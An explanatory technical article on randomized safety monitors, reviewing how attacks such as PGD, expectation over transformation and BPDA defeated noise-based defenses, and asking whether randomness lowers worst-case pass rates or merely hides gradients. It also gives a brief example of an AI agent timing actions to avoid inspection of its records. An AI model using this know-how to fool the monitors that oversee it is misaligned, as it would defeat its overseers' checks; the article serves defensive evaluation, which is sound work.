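# Does randomness in a safety monitor protect it, or only hide its gradients?

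## What randomness in a monitor is meant to do

A monitor reads an input, an output or a record of actions and decides whether to pass or flag it. Spam filters and malware scanners are old examples, and newer monitors watch the traffic of language models. Many monitors contain a random part, such as noise on the input, a model drawn from a set, a verdict sampled from a language model, or a random choice of what to inspect. Designers usually add it so that an attacker cannot predict exactly what the monitor will do. Sometimes this keeps harmful inputs out, but sometimes the same harmful inputs would still get through and are only harder to find with the usual tools. Image classifier researchers have argued since about 2017 over how to tell these two situations apart.

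### Classifiers, thresholds and attacks

Most monitors are built around a classifier, a trained function that turns an input into a score, such as an estimated probability that the input is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent users, so operators often set it according to the share of traffic they are willing to flag. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such a monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It screens conversations with a language model at the AI company Anthropic for help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers set the threshold of one of its classifiers so that it flagged 0.1 percent of a public collection of chats. The finished system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic in a trial run.

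The loss measures how wrong a classifier is on one example. For a harmful input, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to "harmful", so a score of 0.95 means a loss of about 0.05 and a score of 0.10 means a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the loss, while an attacker changes the input to raise it. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input increases the loss fastest, and a single backward pass through a neural network computes it for every pixel at once. Without the gradient, the attacker has to search by trial and error.

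A perturbation is the attacker's change to the input. It needs a limit, because an attacker who may change anything can replace a harmful image with a harmless one. For images, researchers usually cap how much each pixel's value may change. A common cap is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale, a change people hardly notice. Other domains need different limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a malicious program may change a great deal as long as it still does its damage. The same is true of a harmful request written in words.

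The standard attack within such a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write in one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

In this formula, xₜ is the input after t steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the gradient. The attacker takes the sign of the gradient for each pixel, moves the pixel by a small step α in that direction, and then applies Π, which moves any pixel past the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. That conjecture made PGD a natural test for defenses, but it assumes that the gradient points in a direction that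 helps the attacker.

How much the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker knows the model and the defense, while a black-box attacker sees only the answers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave their white-box attacker the architecture, the weights and the distribution of the random draws, but not the draws themselves. Carlini and colleagues defend this with an analogy to cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. They write that a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. A number drawn fresh for each input qualifies, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues also put very little weight on any test that is not adaptive,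 meaning designed with full knowledge of the defense.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. The ideal measure would count only inputs labeled correctly under every permitted perturbation, but nobody can compute that for a network of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, therefore treats the measured figure as an upper bound that a better attack may lower. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists from that ranking labels 93.6 percent of untouched images correctly and 75.28 percent under attack at the 8/255 limit. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47 percent for Mądry and colleagues' approach at almost the same limit.

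Croce and colleagues exclude randomized classifiers from their ranking, admitting only models that always give the same answer for the same input. They grant that randomness can help, but argue that it makes standard attacks much less effective, often without making the model much more robust. They add that robust accuracy would have to be defined differently for randomized classifiers, because the verdict on one input can change from run to run.

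### Where the randomness enters

The oldest place to add randomness is the input. The defense in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. In a simplified test with four ways to pad an image from 330 to 331 pixels a side, attack images built by iterative methods against one padding transferred poorly to the other three, which were in effect different versions of the classifier.

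Noise can also be added inside the network. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) introduced a "noise layer" that adds fresh random numbers to the data passing through it. Part of its appeal was that it saves memory. A hundred copies of AlexNet, an early image network, take up 24 gigabytes, while a noise layer turns one network into an unlimited number of slightly different ones. In their survey of such defenses in *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) also include noise on the network's parameters, and they note that too much noise anywhere lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

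A third design keeps several separately trained classifiers and runs one of them, drawn at random, on each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) study this design in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, partly because it takes little computation. A conventional ensemble runs every member and combines the scores, which takes four to five times as much computation in the robust versions they discuss.

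Language models are often random even when no one has added randomness for security. A language model writes its verdict by drawing each piece of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely it draws. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the same question. About three questions in ten showed no disagreement, and a similar share showed more than 20 percent. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between trials, so a monitor's verdicts on a blatant case would probably vary much less.

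A model's output can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, so that it always takes the most likely next piece of text. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors change the order of addition with the workload. As a result, the same prompt can produce different text when it runs alone than when it shares a batch with other requests (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran a reasoning model on competition mathematics under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit one.

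Hardware noise can flip verdicts too. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, re-ran four judge models ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. Between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. For the main judge, the rate was about 5 percent overall and around 40 percent on the items where its verdict ever changed. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, though rounding is a leading suspected cause, and these judges were ranking chatbots rather than looking for harm. Still, the flips were concentrated on close calls, which is relevant to monitors because an attacker who pushes an input across a threshold will often leave it close to that threshold. Fixing the seed, the number that determines all the random draws of one run, does not remove this noise, so an operator who wants repeatable verdicts also has to control the arithmetic.

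Finally, the operator may randomize which cases it inspects. The natural model is a game like the one in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), where the defender commits to probabilities over several classifiers, a "mixed strategy", and the attacker must choose an input without knowing which classifier will be used. Suppose a team can read 5 percent of an AI agent's records each day. If it always reads the earliest ones, an attacker can avoid inspection by acting later in the day. Drawing the sample at random gives every record a 5 percent chance of inspection.

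### The chance of getting through

All six kinds fit one description. Let r stand for everything random in a single run (the noise, the model drawn, the sampled words, the rounding, the decision to inspect) and let M(x′; r) be the verdict on an input x′ when the draw is r. The pass probability of a harmful input is

P(x′) = Pr over r of [ M(x′; r) lets x′ pass ]

and the worst-case pass probability is the highest value the attacker can reach within the limit:

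V = max P(x′) over all permitted x′

If the team randomly inspects a share q of cases and recognizes harm in a share d of the harmful cases it inspects, the first formula becomes P = 1 − qd, where P is the share of harmful records that pass. If q is 5 percent and the team recognizes harm in every harmful case it inspects, 95 percent of harmful records still pass.

In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of quantity, with an attacker who maximizes the expected error. They treat a deterministic classifier as a special case. For a deterministic monitor, P is always 0 or 1, so V is too. Dbouk and Shanbhag average the attacker's best expected error over test examples and call the result adversarial risk. On harmful inputs only, adversarial risk is the average of V, and one minus that average takes the place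 of robust accuracy.

The order of events in V matters a great deal: the attacker commits to x′ first, and the draw comes afterwards. An attacker who knew the draw could pick a different input for each one, which gives

max over x′ of Pr over r [ x′ passes ] ≤ Pr over r [ some permitted x′ passes ]

Suppose a monitor has ten equally likely draws, and each draw lets through at least one permitted harmful input. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds. If no input works under more than one draw, an attacker who doesn't know the draw succeeds one time in ten, so V is 0.1. If one input works under nine of the ten, V is 0.9, and hiding the draw helps very little. On a single attempt, the entire benefit of hiding the draw is the difference between these two attackers' success rates, which depends on how much the draws' blind spots overlap.

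A low V protects against any single attempt, however good the attacker's search, because no permitted input has a higher chance of passing. But V is hard to measure, because a tester who runs an attack, finds some x′ and estimates P(x′) gets only a lower bound on V. Suppose two monitors each let through 10 percent in such a test. The first may have no input with a higher pass probability, while the second has one that passes 95 percent of the time and that the attack missed. Their test results are the same, but an attacker with a better method could find the input that usually gets past the second monitor.

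The second monitor's failing has a name. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when a defense, by its design, makes them useless to an attacker's search although inputs that fool it still exist. They distinguish three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a step that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from draw to draw, so an attacker who computes one from a single draw misjudges the true direction.
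- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or blow up on their way through a very long computation, such as a network that feeds its output back into itself many times.

Random monitors mostly produce the stochastic type, which an attacker can counter by averaging over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Carlini and colleagues point out that a defense can make gradient-based attacks fail without shrinking the set of inputs that fool it. Noise can both lower V somewhat and spoil the gradient, so a failed PGD attack does not show how much of each has happened.

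### Four costs to the attacker

V leaves out much of what matters to an attacker. Randomness can make an attack harder or easier in four ways.

Noisy gradients first increase the amount of computation an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps. An attacker who averages 30 draws at each step of a 1,000-step attack computes 30,000 gradients instead of 1,000. The extra computation is a nuisance for a hobbyist but trivial for a well-funded group, and once the attacker has found an input, it works as well as ever.

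Success per attempt is the probability that the attacker's submitted input passes the monitor. It is at most V, and it matters most to an attacker who gets only one try.

A black-box attacker has no access to the monitor's gradients and must learn from its verdicts, so the number of queries matters. If verdicts sometimes flip by chance, each one carries less information, and the attacker may need to submit the same input several times.

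Exposure is the risk that a flagged attempt leads to a closed account, an investigation or, for an AI agent inside a company, a shutdown. It depends on the setting at least as much as on the monitor. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker for whom querying is "cheap and not risky". Such an attacker can resubmit an input until the monitor's randomness happens to let it through. Randomly inspecting 5 percent of records lets 95 percent of harmful attempts pass, but it can still deter someone who expects to act a hundred times and must not be caught even once.

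A kind of randomness can add a lot to one of these burdens on the attacker and little to another, so each kind has to be judged on all four. It also has to be compared with a deterministic version of the same monitor. Lucas and colleagues build one by resetting the seed before every prediction, so the noise is the same each time. For a set of classifiers, the deterministic version runs all of them and combines their scores, and for rounding noise it uses more precise arithmetic. If the deterministic version burdens the attacker just as much, the protection comes from some other part of the design, such as averaging over several noisy copies or cleaning up the input, and the operator could have it without unpredictable verdicts.

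## Random noise in the gradients and how averaging removes it

Expectation over transformation (EOT) gives an attacker a usable gradient for a randomized classifier by averaging gradients over many random draws. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers used EOT and a few related techniques to defeat most of the well-known defenses that relied on random noise. Several of these attacks later turned out not to need the averaging.

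### Why one draw misleads

Suppose a classifier pads each image in one of four ways, chosen at random, and brightening a certain pixel slightly changes the loss by +4 under the first padding, −3 under the second, +2 under the third and +1 under the fourth. An attacker who draws the second padding will darken the pixel, which makes the image less effective against the other three. Averaged over all four, brightening the pixel raises the loss by 1, so an attacker who cannot know which padding will come up should brighten it.

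Write L(x; r) for the loss on input x when the random draw is r, and E for the average over draws. The attacker wants to raise the average loss, and its gradient obeys a simple identity:

∇ₓ E[ L(x; r) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(x; r) ]

The left side is the direction the attacker needs. The right side is an average of ordinary gradients, each computed with one backward pass under one draw. The two are equal because a gradient is built from differences, and averaging differences gives the same result as averaging first and then taking the difference. If there are infinitely many possible draws, the loss also has to be reasonably smooth for this to hold. So the attacker can estimate the left side by averaging the gradients from a sample of draws.

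The attacker uses the average loss as a proxy for the pass probability, which is harder to optimize directly. A tiny change to the input usually flips no verdicts, so counting verdicts gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The loss does respond to tiny changes, and inputs with a high average loss tend to have a high pass probability. The proxy is imperfect because a very high loss on a few draws can raise the average while most draws still give the correct verdict.

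EOT combined with projected gradient descent (PGD) runs as follows:

1. Draw m fresh settings of the defense's randomness.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input under each setting.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Take one PGD step, using the sign of the average.
5. Return to the first step with the new input and m new draws.

In symbols, the average simply replaces the single gradient in the PGD formula:

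xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(xₜ; rⱼ) ) ]

With m = 1, this is plain PGD on whatever draw comes up.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. The randomness came from viewpoint, lighting and camera noise rather than from a defense. They first tested the method on 1,000 digital images, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4 percent of the time. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labeled 82 of them "rifle" and 2 correctly.

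They also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. An attacker can only perturb a monitor's input by a limited amount, so if the randomness covers a wide enough range, there may be no permitted input that works under most draws. In that case, averaging cannot help the attacker find one.

### How many draws it takes

Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1, and the slopes from single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. One draw then gives the right sign about 54 percent of the time. Averaging m independent draws divides the standard deviation by √m, so averaging 100 draws reduces it to 1, the size of the true slope, and gives the right sign about 84 percent of the time. Averaging 400 draws gives the right sign about 98 percent of the time.

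In general, bringing noise and signal level takes

m ≈ (noise ÷ signal)²

draws per step. If the defender doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many draws. That is polynomial growth, and it is a much weaker barrier than a secret key gives, where each extra bit doubles the work of guessing. The number of possible draws does not appear in the formula. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one, and an average of 100 gradients is about as accurate for a million possible transformations as for a thousand, if the scatter is the same. The defender can't raise the noise without limit either, because the classifier has to read the same noisy input.

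*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) measured the extra work on 100 photographs. Against versions of the classifier without randomness, the attack needed fewer than 20 steps to raise the probability of the attacker's chosen label to 0.8. One of the randomized defenses adds noise to every pixel and then rounds the colors to fewer levels. With noise of up to a tenth of the brightness range, the attack needed about 45 steps to reach a probability of only 0.6, and with twice as much noise it needed about 140. For a second defense, doubling the noise raised the number of steps from 35 to 100. In both cases the number of steps roughly tripled, which is consistent with polynomial growth, though two noise levels are too few to establish it.

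A white-box attacker defeated all three randomized defenses that Sharad and colleagues tested. They describe the attack as "moderately harder" and suggest that this might be enough where an attacker has to produce an input in real time. Successful perturbations also had to be larger, by a quarter or more for the two defenses that add noise to every pixel. The increase in size is arguably the more interesting result, because a faster computer does not help an attacker who has reached the limit on perturbation size.

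### The 2018 case study

In their work on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The designers claimed that all nine could withstand a white-box attacker, but offered no proofs. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set. The one that partly survived was not randomized. The other two defenses trained the classifier on attack images, and their designers' claims stood.

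Randomness was central to three of the seven. The best known, from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomly resizes an image to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. It had helped its designers take second place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. They wrote that the strongest attack would consider all of these patterns at once, but called this "computationally impossible" and said it "may not even converge". They tested an attack on 21 fixed patterns instead. On one standard network, the strongest version of this attack left 32.8 percent of the images correctly classified.

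Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that figure to 0.0 percent. A fresh sample of patterns at each step was enough, so they did not have to consider all the patterns at once. Their attack computed 30,000 gradients per image, less than two and a half times the number of patterns.

An attacker who draws new patterns at every step also avoids overfitting to a fixed set. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, one of the stronger attacks was built against a fixed set of 21 patterns. It reduced accuracy to 0.6 percent on those patterns, but accuracy was 62.9 percent when the defense drew new ones, because the attack had found images that worked against few patterns outside the set.

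Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack image as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, and all 1,000 of their images did. An image with a pass probability of 0.7 would pass ten times in a row less than 3 percent of the time, so nearly all of these images must have had pass probabilities close to 1. The worst-case pass probability for this defense was therefore also close to 1, and hiding the random draw gave the operator almost no protection.

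Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed a second defense, a family of input transformations that included random cropping and rescaling, dropping random pixels and filling them back in, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. They reported over 60 percent accuracy for the strongest versions and thought it particularly important that the attacker did not know the random draws. EOT alone defeated the cropping. The other two methods also contain steps with no usable derivative, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In BPDA, the attacker runs the real defense forward but replaces those steps with similar, differentiable ones when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0 percent.

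### Stochastic activation pruning and its correction

The third randomized defense comes from *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018). It draws on game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often a random one. The method randomly sets some of the neurons' outputs to zero at each layer of an already trained network. It is more likely to keep large outputs, and it scales up the ones it keeps to make up for the loss. The final answer is an average over several runs.

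Dhillon and colleagues tested against an attacker who averages gradients over samples, but most of those tests took a single gradient step. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging gradients over ten random draws at each, and reported 0 percent accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

That result was wrong about the defense as published. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 team had rebuilt the defense without the averaging over several runs. The team had then doubled the number of draws that decide which neurons survive, to restore accuracy on ordinary images, and this left much less randomness. The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, producing the attacker's chosen label on fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps.

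A different method still broke the defense. Dhillon and Carlini noticed that attack images made for the original, unpruned network fooled the pruned one 70 percent of the time. So they ran the pruned network forward but took all the gradients from the original, and the pruned network's accuracy dropped to 0.1 percent.

This may be the clearest example in the literature of randomness that hides a gradient and does little else. The pruned network made nearly the same mistakes as the original network, and almost every image had a permitted perturbation that fooled it. The pruning only made those perturbations hard to find by following the gradient. The case also shows that EOT can miss such perturbations, since a tester who had run only the 2018 attack on the correct version would have called the defense robust.

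### Plain attacks that work without averaging

After 2018, researchers generally assumed that a random defense at least forces the attacker to use EOT, which multiplies the computation needed by ten or thirty. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They attacked five defenses that earlier work had broken with EOT, using only one draw per step and adjusting the number and size of the steps.

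| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

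The defense once thought to need a "computationally impossible" attack fell to 200 gradients per image.

Two of the rows deserve less weight. The row for stochastic activation pruning probably inherits the mistake that the erratum corrected, because Gao and colleagues reused the 2018 settings and code. The defense that keeps only the largest activations is not random. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* explains in its appendix that the earlier attackers had added noise themselves to smooth out this defense's jumpy gradients. The other three rows support the claim directly, as does a test on a simple defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With a total of 50 gradients, 50 steps using one gradient each did exactly as well as 10 steps that each averaged 5.

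Many small steps average out the noise by themselves. If a pixel's noise is ten times its signal, and the attacker uses 100 gradients for 100 small steps instead of one averaged step, each step has a 54 percent chance of moving the pixel the right way. After 100 steps, the pixel has moved a net distance of about 8 steps in the right direction, with random variation of about 10. Signal and noise are then nearly equal, much as they are after averaging 100 draws. This works only if the steps are small enough that the true gradient hardly changes along the way. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao and colleagues cut the step size to a hundredth of the original for random cropping. In their other experiments, plain PGD did better with small steps and EOT with larger ones.

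EOT starts to help when the noise is large. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, then takes a majority vote over 500 noisy copies. They aimed for one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. With 1,000 gradients in total, taking 100 steps that each averaged 10 gradients succeeded on 40.3 percent of images, a modest gain over the 34.8 percent for 1,000 steps that used one gradient each. The network's accuracy on clean images was much lower under this noise, at 57 percent compared with about 76 percent for the same type of network without noise.

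Designers still cite the extra computation EOT requires as protection. *MOAT* (2026) describes a defense for image models against inputs designed to make them run slowly. It argues that random resizing would force a fully informed attacker to use EOT, "significantly increasing attack cost and generation time". The results of Gao and colleagues may not apply here, because an attack on speed has a different aim from one on accuracy. But on their evidence, random resizing could easily add no computation for the attacker, and a designer who relies on it should measure how much it adds.

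### The breaking of BaRT

If a little randomness is too weak, a defense can use much more. Edward Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019, which draws on 25 image transformations. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, color changes and denoising among them. For every image, BaRT randomly picks several transformations, their order and their strength. Its designers tested it against EOT combined with BPDA, the strongest attack then available, and reported robust accuracy 24 times better than that of earlier defenses, and it was not broken until three years later.

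*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found two weaknesses in earlier tests of the defense. One, unrelated to randomness, was in how the original test handled transformations without a derivative. It trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and took gradients through that network. Each output pixel of the network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not imitate cropping, which moves pixels much farther on an image 224 pixels wide.

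The original code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. BaRT's accuracy was 52.3 percent when the attack used the imitation networks, 36.5 percent when it passed the gradient straight through as if every transformation did nothing, and 25.2 percent when it used exact gradients wherever they existed. All of these attacks averaged over draws, so more than half of the apparent robustness had come from bad gradients that averaging could not repair.

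The second weakness was the noise. To study it separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built a new defense from 33 transformations with usable derivatives and automatically tuned their strengths to maximize robustness. The defense's accuracy on Imagenette was 89.0 percent on clean images, 70.8 percent under standard EOT, and 6.3 percent under their own attack.

The difference came mostly from noise reduction. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T gradient steps shrinks roughly as

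1/T + σ/√T

where σ is the spread of the gradient estimates. Once the second term dominates, halving σ lets the attacker reach the same error in a quarter of the steps. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so this is only a guide, but the experiments fit it well. Sitawarin and colleagues made three changes to standard EOT:

- They averaged the classifier's raw outputs over the draws and computed a simple loss on that average, where standard EOT computes a separate loss for each draw.
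- They gave less weight to the parts of the network whose gradients agreed least from draw to draw.
- They added momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward into later steps and so averages over time as well as over draws.

Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23 percent, while the other two changes together reduced it only to 51 percent. The full attack kept improving for more than a thousand steps, which is one reason nobody had seen this earlier. A tester who ran a hundred steps of standard EOT would have thought the defense held.

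AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, did even worse than standard EOT, leaving the classifier with 85.5 percent accuracy. It usually stops working on an image after the classifier's first error. This saves time against a deterministic classifier, but when the classifier is random, that error may just be due to chance.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, by contrast, the same attack left 29.9 percent accuracy, compared with 33.8 percent for standard EOT and zero for an undefended network. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a figure of 29 percent as a reason to count BaRT among the few defenses that still resist attacks designed for them. That seems generous, because in the same experiments a deterministic network trained on attack images by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.3 percent, with about the same accuracy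 on clean images. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival defense, later reported accuracy below 10 percent for BaRT on two larger networks, at a perturbation limit a quarter of the size that Sitawarin and colleagues used on Imagenette.

Either a better attack would lower the remaining 29.9 percent further, or the transformations really do reduce the worst-case pass probability on small images. Gao and colleagues offer an explanation less favorable to the defense. They argue that this kind of remaining robustness comes from errors the transformations cause, and that it shrinks as the classifier learns to tolerate the transformations.

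### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes only the part of the gradient that changes from draw to draw. If a defense also shifts every gradient in the same wrong direction, averaging does not remove that shift. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this idea to defend against attackers who see only the classifier's scores. The defense adds a fixed bias to what those scores reveal, and it kept its performance against an attacker who averages repeated answers. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove the bias was the cause. An attacker who knows about a fixed bias may also be able to work around it, as Dhillon and Carlini did when they took their gradients from another network. A fixed bias needs no random draws, so a deterministic monitor can use it just as well.

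## Why the protection fades when accuracy is restored

A classifier trained on clean photographs mislabels many that a defense has randomly blurred or made noisy. Designers therefore usually retrain it on images that have been through the defense, and many also take a vote among its predictions on several random copies of each image. Gao and colleagues argue that these repairs undo the defense, because the noise protects a classifier only by making it err. Once it no longer errs under the noise, they say, it is as easy to attack as it was without any. They support this with a proof for a very simple case and with experiments on photographs, which are the stronger evidence.

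### Invariance to the random draw

A classifier F is invariant to a random transformation t if

F( t(x; r) ) = F(x) for every input x and every draw r

A random transformation gives no protection if the monitor is perfectly invariant to it. Suppose the defense pads each image at random, and the monitor's output is the same for every padding. An attacker can then ignore the padding and search for an image that passes the unpadded monitor, because that image will also pass with any padding.

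Operators still want considerable invariance, since the verdict on an innocent input shouldn't depend on where the random padding lands. Retraining on transformed inputs teaches the classifier to ignore the transformation. In principle, a classifier could be invariant on ordinary inputs and still vary on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues recommend that future defenses aim for this, but ordinary retraining doesn't seem to achieve it.

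### A one-dimensional example

In the example that Gao and colleagues use for their proof, each input is a single number x. Half the inputs belong to an upper class with mean 1 and half to a lower class with mean −1. Both classes follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Without a defense, the best classifier checks whether x is above 0. Let the attacker move x by at most 0.5, and write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

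The undefended classifier classifies Φ(1) = 84.1 percent of inputs correctly. The attacker moves every input toward the other class, which reduces this to Φ(0.5) = 69.1 percent. Of the inputs classified correctly before the attack, 69.1/84.1 = 82.2 percent are still classified correctly after it. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by this ratio. "Survival rate" is a clearer name, because robust accuracy normally counts all inputs.

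The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1, where the mean represents a transformation's systematic effect on its inputs. This moves the class means to 2 and 0 and raises the variance to 2, but the classifier still splits at 0. It therefore classifies Φ(2/√2) = 92.1 percent of the upper class correctly but only half of the lower class, for an average of 71.1 percent. Under attack, accuracy falls to 85.6 percent on the upper class and 36.2 percent on the lower, for an average of 60.9 percent.

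Retraining moves the threshold to 1, halfway between the new class means. Clean accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0 percent, and accuracy under attack to Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8 percent. The last repair is a majority vote. With the threshold at 1, more than half of the draws fall on the same side of it as x, so with enough votes the majority always matches the undefended classifier's answer.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (all inputs) | Survival rate |
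|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

At this limit, the noise never protected anything. The survival rate rises with the noise and falls again with the repairs, as Gao and colleagues predict, but robust accuracy drops by 8 percentage points when the defender adds the noise and recovers with the repairs. The survival rate rises only because the noise lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, and the inputs it spoils are dropped from the rate's denominator.

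The vote also changes which inputs an attacker can safely submit. If the upper class is harmful and an attacker moves a harmful input from 0.3 to −0.2, the retrained monitor lets it through 58 percent of the time on a single draw and almost every time with a vote over 500 draws. A harmful input that the attacker can only push down to 0.7 passes 24 percent of the time on one draw and almost never with the vote. Voting pushes each pass probability toward 0 or 1, so an attacker who can choose among several inputs will pick one that is almost certain to pass.

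### How much the theorem proves

In the theorem, a designer raises the threshold from 0 toward 1 and then adds the vote. At each stage, the defended classifier agrees more often with the undefended one, its clean accuracy rises, and its survival rate strictly falls.

Gao and colleagues carry out the proof for an attacker with a limit of 1. At that limit, robust accuracy in this example is exactly 50 percent whatever the threshold and the amount of noise, so

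survival rate = 50% ÷ clean accuracy

The survival rates for the four classifiers are 59.4, 70.4, 65.8 and 59.4 percent. The number of inputs that withstand the attack never changes, so anything that raises clean accuracy must lower these rates. The theorem is correct, but for this reason it is weak evidence about protection.

Against a stronger attacker, with a limit of 1.5, adding noise raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 30.9 to 39.1 percent. This attacker pushes most inputs across the threshold, and the noise randomly turns some of the resulting wrong answers back into right ones.

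An operator could do better by moving the threshold than by adding noise. A monitor faces attacks from one side only, since nobody tries to get a harmless input flagged. With the noise added and no retraining, the monitor flags half of all harmless inputs and catches 63.8 percent of harmful ones attacked at the 1.5 limit. A deterministic monitor with its threshold at −1 also flags half of the harmless inputs, but catches 69.1 percent of the harmful ones. At the 0.5 limit the gap is wider, 85.6 percent with noise against 93.3 percent without. In this example, the defense helps by shifting the average, which makes the monitor stricter, while the randomness only makes the two classes harder to tell apart.

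### Before and after fine-tuning

Real images are a better test because a network can respond to noise in more ways than moving one threshold. Gao and colleagues started with a network that labeled 96.9 percent of Imagenette photographs correctly. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to its input images: adding noise, two kinds of blur, swirling, coarsening the color levels, and removing some frequency components. They attacked the combination before and after fine-tuning the network for 30 passes over transformed training images. The attack took 200 PGD steps at the 8/255 limit, and a majority vote over 500 draws decided each label.

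Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy back above 90 percent, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Most of the resistance disappeared before most of the accuracy returned, so stopping the fine-tuning early would not have been a good compromise.

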